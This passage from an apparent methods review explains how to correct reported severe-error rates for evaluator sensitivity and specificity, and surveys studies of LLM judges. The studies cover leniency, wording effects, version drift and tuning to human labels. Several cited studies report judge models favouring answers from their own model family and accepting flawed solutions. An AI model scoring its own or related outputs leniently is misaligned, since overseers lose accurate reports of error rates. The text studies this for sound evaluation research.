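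If a check reports some errors, researchers can work out what the true rate would be under different assumptions about the check's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reported rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56% if sensitivity were about 0.2 and specificity between 0.95 and 1. They present this only as an illustration. They hadn't measured specificity, and their sensitivity figure was the share of recurring problems caught, not the share of faulty conversations caught.

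### When the specialists make mistakes too

The correction assumes that researchers know which calibration outputs contain a severe error, but specialists who judge this may also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. The specialists who checked AI research reports for Huang and colleagues also missed many planted errors.

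Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs contain a severe error. Specialists find 40 of them and evaluators find 30, and neither group raises false alarms. If all 30 are among the specialists' 40, the evaluators' sensitivity appears to be 30/40 = 0.75 instead of 30/50 = 0.60. The corrected rate is then 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%, the rate the specialists would have reported, instead of the true 5%. When the calibration set is a random sample, the correction can only make the evaluators' rate match the specialists'.

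Choi and colleagues show that researchers can apply the same formula again to correct for the specialists' mistakes. If the specialists' sensitivity is 0.80, the true rate is 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%. But the second correction adds uncertainty, and measuring the specialists' sensitivity requires labels more reliable than theirs. If nobody knows how accurate the specialists are, a single label per output isn't enough to determine the true rate.

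To estimate the evaluators' sensitivity from imperfect labels, Choi and colleagues also have to assume that the two groups make mistakes independently. That assumption is doubtful for language model outputs, because a fluent, confident answer can mislead both a crowdworker and a specialist. If both groups miss the same errors, the evaluators will look more sensitive than they are.

### When planted errors differ from natural ones

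Planted errors avoid this problem because researchers know where they put them. But they can give the wrong sensitivity if they are easier or harder to notice than the model's own errors. Suppose evaluators catch 80% of planted errors but only 40% of the model's own, and raise no false alarms. If the true error rate is 5%, they report 2%, and the correction raises that rate only to 0.02 / 0.80 = 2.5%. If planted errors are harder to spot than the model's own, the corrected rate is too high.

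The outputs without a severe error also have to be realistic, because many real outputs have minor errors that evaluators may mistake for severe ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs are flawless, 150 have a minor error and 50 have a severe one. Evaluators catch 60% of the severe errors and wrongly flag 0.2% of the flawless outputs and 6% of those with a minor error, so they report a severe error rate of about 4.1%. If researchers measured specificity only on flawless outputs, they would use 0.998, and the corrected rate would be about 6.5% instead of the true 5%.

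Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or prompt type could make a judge behave differently in the real evaluation than on the calibration set. They suggest measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's rate and then combining the results. For planted errors, the groups could include wrong numbers, false claims and missing warnings.

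Dobi and colleagues take their validation samples from the same stream of content that they are measuring, because a set chosen for convenience can produce inaccurate error rates. To find enough rare violations, they oversample content that software gives a high risk score, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. In three policy areas, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Researchers evaluating a chatbot could look for natural severe errors the same way, for example by oversampling answers that mention drug doses. They could then check whether evaluators catch natural errors as often as planted ones.

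### What to publish

Fiedler proposes a reporting checklist for automated judges that includes sensitivity, specificity, J and the design of the calibration set. For human evaluators, readers need the following to correct a rate themselves:

- the number of outputs and the number recorded as severe, for each model, before any correction
- the rule for combining evaluators' answers, with sensitivity and specificity measured under that same rule, since a majority vote can catch fewer errors than one person does
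- the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, such as "60 of 100", because percentages alone don't show how uncertain they are
- a table of true against recorded labels, if the form has more than two
- the source of the calibration outputs, including whether the errors were planted, who decided on their severity and how often those people disagreed
- the interval around the corrected rate and which kinds of uncertainty it covers

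Much of this can fit in a short paragraph: "Evaluators recorded a severe error in 30 of 1,000 outputs. In a hidden test, they caught 60 of 100 planted severe errors and wrongly flagged 5 of 500 other outputs. The corrected rate is 3.4% (95% interval 0.9% to 5.9%)." A reader who thinks the planted errors were too easy to catch can recalculate the rate with a lower sensitivity, such as 0.40 instead of 0.60, which gives 5.1%. Researchers who haven't tested their evaluators can publish the corrected rate for several plausible values of sensitivity and specificity, and label those values as assumptions.

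## Whether automated judges avoid the bias

If positivity bias comes from tact or haste, using automated judges instead of people should remove it. A language model has no colleagues to offend and no pay that depends on how fast it works, and it can apply the same instructions to the thousandth answer as to the first. Automated judges could also check human evaluators by rating the same outputs and flagging severe errors that the evaluators didn't record.

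Automated judges are also cheap and consistent. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with six clinicians on answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. Rating one answer cost $9.17 with a clinician and about $0.12 with the most expensive model. Pairs of models agreed more than pairs of clinicians (0.51 against 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement). When models repeated the task, their agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.85.

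Judges can also come close to experts when they have a good answer to compare with. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had three specialist physicians score chatbot answers for accuracy. Scores from a GPT-4 judge that saw a reference answer had a rank correlation of 0.758 with the physicians' scores, and judges without a reference did less well. But rank correlation only measures whether the judge puts answers in the same order as the physicians, so a judge that rated every answer one point too high would have the same correlation.

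Automated judges may also be lenient towards an answer's author. In the Rwandan study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of giving a higher score were 1.66 times as high for answers from its own model family, although the clinicians favoured other clinicians' answers even more (2.65). *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a positivity bias in models that check solutions to problems. They tend to accept flawed solutions, including their own and those of related models. Models may also have learned tact from human writing. Zhao and Hawkins found that some chose soft wording even when their only goal was to inform.

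### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured how often automated judges accept wrong answers. They had language models write feedback on the mistakes in 366 Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

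Most of the judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Overall accuracy would not show how much invalid feedback they missed. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are invalid, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid ones and catches 25% of the invalid ones is right 91% of the time. A judge that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Its ability to tell the two apart (signal-detection d′) was about 1.07, almost the same as that of a judge that catches 25% and wrongly rejects 4% (1.08). It caught more because its threshold for rejecting feedback was lower, 0.45 instead of 1.21. If 7.5% of the feedback were invalid, Gemini would report about 19% as invalid.

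Jain and colleagues tested several ways to combine the 14 judges. The table shows the largest error each method made when estimating the share of a model's feedback that was valid. The researchers calculated the figures for the two voting rules after repairing many of the judges' missing verdicts. Before the repair, a majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, not much better than the worst single judge.

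| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 4.8 |
| Reject if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject | 2.8 |
| Statistical correction using human labels | 1.2 |

The four-vote rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. No voting rule could have caught the 26% that every judge missed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) states that panels reduce the variation between judges but not the biases they share.

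The statistical correction used human labels for five models to estimate how often each judge was wrong, then predicted the share of valid feedback from the sixth. It extends the idea behind the Rogan–Gladen estimator to many judges. It assumes that a judge is equally good at catching every model's errors. This may not hold, because *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the ability of the model that wrote a solution affects how easily judges detect its errors. The correction improves the estimated rate but doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are wrong.

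The verdicts don't show whether a judge missed an error or detected it and accepted the feedback anyway. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may catch more errors. But high accuracy doesn't remove differences in leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale, which were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. On one group of questions, some judges made only false-positive errors and others made only false-negative ones.

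### The same question asked both ways

Automated judges, like people, are sensitive to question polarity. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, January 2026) tested 14 judges with pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?". The four tasks were to detect toxic text, false answers, ungrammatical sentences and responses that gave usable help with a prohibited goal. A consistent judge would say "yes" to exactly one question in each pair.

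| Model family | Judges | Contradictory pairs, averaged over the tasks | Tendency towards "yes" (+) or "no" (−), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 4 | 7.9% to 66.3% | +0.2 to +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6 | 7.0% to 59.5% | −18.2 to +2.2 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 5.7% to 7.6% | −1.4 to −0.6 |

The LLaMA models leaned towards "yes", the OpenAI models leaned towards "no", and the Qwen models were split. The models that contradicted themselves most often were small. GPT-5 contradicted itself on only 2.1% of the toxicity pairs, but even that could matter when errors are rare. If 3% of outputs are toxic and all the contradictions go in one direction, changing the question could move the reported rate by about two percentage points.

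The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Judges tended to answer "yes" about toxicity and grammar and "no" about truthfulness and prohibited help. The prohibited help task is the closest to a harm flag, and it also produced the most contradictions. A judge that tends to answer "no" when asked whether a response gives dangerous help will report too few dangerous responses, as would a human evaluator with the same tendency.

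### Comparisons with health experts

Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT rate 101 health messages written by language models. Most were about the proper use of antibiotics and similar drugs. Experts had already rated the messages on the same five criteria, each from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The experts' median total was 16 out of 25, compared with 18 for Claude and Gemini and 19 for ChatGPT.

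The difference is greatest at the bottom of the scale:

| Rater | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11.7% | 13.9% | 38.0% | 33.1% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 46.3% | 14.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 10.7% | 26.5% | 40.6% | 22.2% |
| Claude | 0% | 3.2% | 38.8% | 49.7% | 8.3% |

If a score of 1 counted as a severe error, the severe error rate would be 11.7% based on the experts' scores and between 0% and 1.4% based on the models' scores. ChatGPT and Gemini gave a 2 almost as often as the experts did but hardly ever gave a 1. This pattern would be consistent with the models softening their harshest scores, but they could also have missed the worst faults.

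Claude and Gemini, however, rated the quality of the information more strictly than the experts did, perhaps because many messages lacked citations. The experts also agreed only moderately with each other, and Di Pumpo and colleagues treat their ratings as a point of comparison rather than as the truth. In addition, a health message rated "poor" isn't necessarily dangerous.

Williams and colleagues found that some model judges were lenient and others were strict. Clinicians and models scored about 3,000 answers on 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of giving a higher score were 5.81 times the clinicians', and it was too lenient on 8 criteria. GPT-5's odds were 0.33 times the clinicians', and it was too harsh on 8. Claude 4.1 Opus came closest to the clinicians overall but matched them on only 4 criteria. Combining judges helped little, since the best combination matched the clinicians on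 5.

All the judges failed at rating the potential for demographic bias. Virtually all of them gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some. Researchers who relied on the judges would have reported almost no bias of this kind. All the judges except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content. Gemini and Claude favoured long answers much more than the clinicians did, which suggests that length can mislead automated judges as well as crowdworkers.

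*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that some differences between human and model ratings may reflect human biases. If clinicians rated answers harshly for sounding machine-written, for example, a fair automated judge would look lenient by comparison.

Whether an automated judge scores answers higher or lower than a human does depends on the model. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with a human expert on 302 answers. On average, four judges gave higher scores than the expert, and GPT-5.4 gave slightly lower ones. Most of the scoring criteria described faults, so the four lenient judges rated the answers as less faulty than the expert did.

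### Strict overall, lenient about the worst

Two studies from August 2026 compared automated judges with human raters using the many-facet Rasch model, which separates a rater's strictness from the quality of the work. Both used texts written by people, not models.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays by students on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models were stricter than the human graders, and the strictest averaged 189 points below the human scores. The other model averaged 30 points above them. Yet all 12 models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so a researcher who looked only at correlations would have thought the models nearly interchangeable.

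Strictness also changed between versions of a model:

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a developer's automated judge became stricter between two tests, the chatbot would seem to have got worse even if its answers were identical. Sunkavalli recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of work. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest needed about 100. When Sunkavalli adjusted each version separately using 100 human-scored essays, the false drop of 133 points disappeared on average.

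An automated judge that scores below humans on average can still score the worst work above them. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because essays with very low human scores include some that the human graders marked too harshly. Sunkavalli therefore checked four sets of English essays that each had two human graders. The pattern held in two sets, was absent in the third and was reversed in the fourth.

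The other study, by Sachdeva and Boudol, found something similar in ratings of hate speech. All nine models flagged hateful features more readily than the median human rater. But relative to their general strictness, they were mostly less likely to label a comment as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide. The researchers' reading of examples suggests that the models interpreted these severe items more literally than people did. A judge may therefore reserve the worst label for cases that fit the label's exact wording, even if it has no bias toward kindness.

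In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the most severe questions first, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers.

### Telling a judge to be harsh

Developers can tell a lenient judge to be stricter. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this with a model that rated other models' explanations on nine criteria. Adding three lines to its prompt, including "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", lowered most of the average scores and spread the scores out more. For one model's explanations, the average for factuality fell from 4.74 to 4.60 out of 5. Overton concludes that harshness made the judge more useful, but the test had no correct answers to compare the scores with, so the harsher judge may have found real flaws or just marked everything down.

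*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) distinguishes a harsh tone from harsh rules. Simply calling the grader of a computer-science exam "HARSH" changed its average error by less than two points in each of three models. The average error rose to between 20 and 26 points when the prompt added two rules: give the lowest defensible score for flawed work, and give no partial credit for programs that didn't run. The second rule contradicted the exam's marking scheme, and on its own it made two of the models stop grading.

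Judges respond when their instructions change what counts as unsafe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges strict rules and then more lenient ones. Between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". A judge should follow the rules it receives, but this means that the same outputs can produce very different error rates, so readers need to know the exact instructions.

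Researchers have to measure both hits and false alarms to find out whether a harsh instruction improves detection or only moves the threshold. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave models correct and incorrect step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In a preliminary test, telling one model to be as strict as possible raised its false alarm rate by 12.28 percentage points. They didn't report whether the model also caught more real errors.

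Their main experiment measured both, but it tested a different influence. Before judging a solution, the model saw a record of itself checking and repairing another solution. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, false alarms fell and the threshold rose, with no detectable gain in ability. For example, Ministral's false-alarm rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6%, and the share of faulty solutions it caught fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. By the usual formulas, its ability hardly changed (1.37 to 1.40), while its threshold rose from −1.18 to −1.02.

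Becoming more lenient improved Ministral's judgments because it had been rejecting most of the correct solutions. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 of its original false alarms and judged 41 of them simply wrong. The best threshold depends on the judge. A harsh instruction would probably have made Ministral worse, but it might help a judge that accepts almost everything.

More detailed instructions may work better than harsh ones, but the evidence for both is similar. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured leniency fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long one, while accuracy stayed about the same. The longer prompt seems to have raised the threshold for accepting an answer rather than improved the ability to judge it.

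*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking judges for a graded verdict instead of a yes or no. Researchers can then apply different cut-offs and plot the errors a judge catches against its false alarms. If a harsh prompt only moves the judge's threshold, its results will lie on the same curve as the ordinary prompt's, but if it improves detection, the judge will catch more errors at the same false-alarm rate.

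### Learning leniency from people

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences, and people tend to prefer agreeable answers. Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest that this training also makes chatbots lenient when they judge texts, though they didn't test the idea.

Human leniency can also enter more directly, because developers often tune a judge to match human ratings. They may train it on the ratings, include rated examples in its instructions or adjust its scores afterwards. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the biases in those evaluations. Adjusting the scores can have the same effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) avoided fitting its judges' scores to human labels because this would have removed any consistent difference between the two.

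In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, evaluators recorded 30 of the 50 severe errors as severe and the other 20 as minor. Suppose a developer tests two automated judges against those labels. The first reproduces the evaluators' labels exactly. The second labels all 50 severe errors as severe and nothing else as severe.

| | Judge that copies the evaluators | Judge that is always right |
|---|---|---|
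| Outputs flagged as severe | 30 | 50 |
| Agreement with the evaluators | 100% | 98% |
| Apparent false alarms | 0 | 20 |
| Severe errors caught | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Reported severe-error rate | 3% | 5% |

The developer would choose the first judge, because the second seems to raise 20 false alarms. The paper could then report that the judge agrees perfectly with people, and the 3% rate would seem to have support from two sources, although both come from the same lenient labels. More ratings from the same evaluators wouldn't reveal the problem. Correcting the judge's rate with their labels wouldn't either, since that would also give 3%.

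Planting errors in answers can reveal positivity bias in an automated judge, because the severity of those errors doesn't depend on the human evaluators' labels. The developer should keep the altered answers out of the judge's training data.

Disagreements between a judge and the evaluators are also worth checking. In the example, specialists would need to read only the 20 outputs that the second judge flagged and the evaluators didn't, and they would find a severe error in every one. A real judge would also raise some false alarms. The specialists would not see errors that both the judge and the evaluators had missed, so to estimate how many there are, they would have to read a random sample of the outputs that neither flagged.
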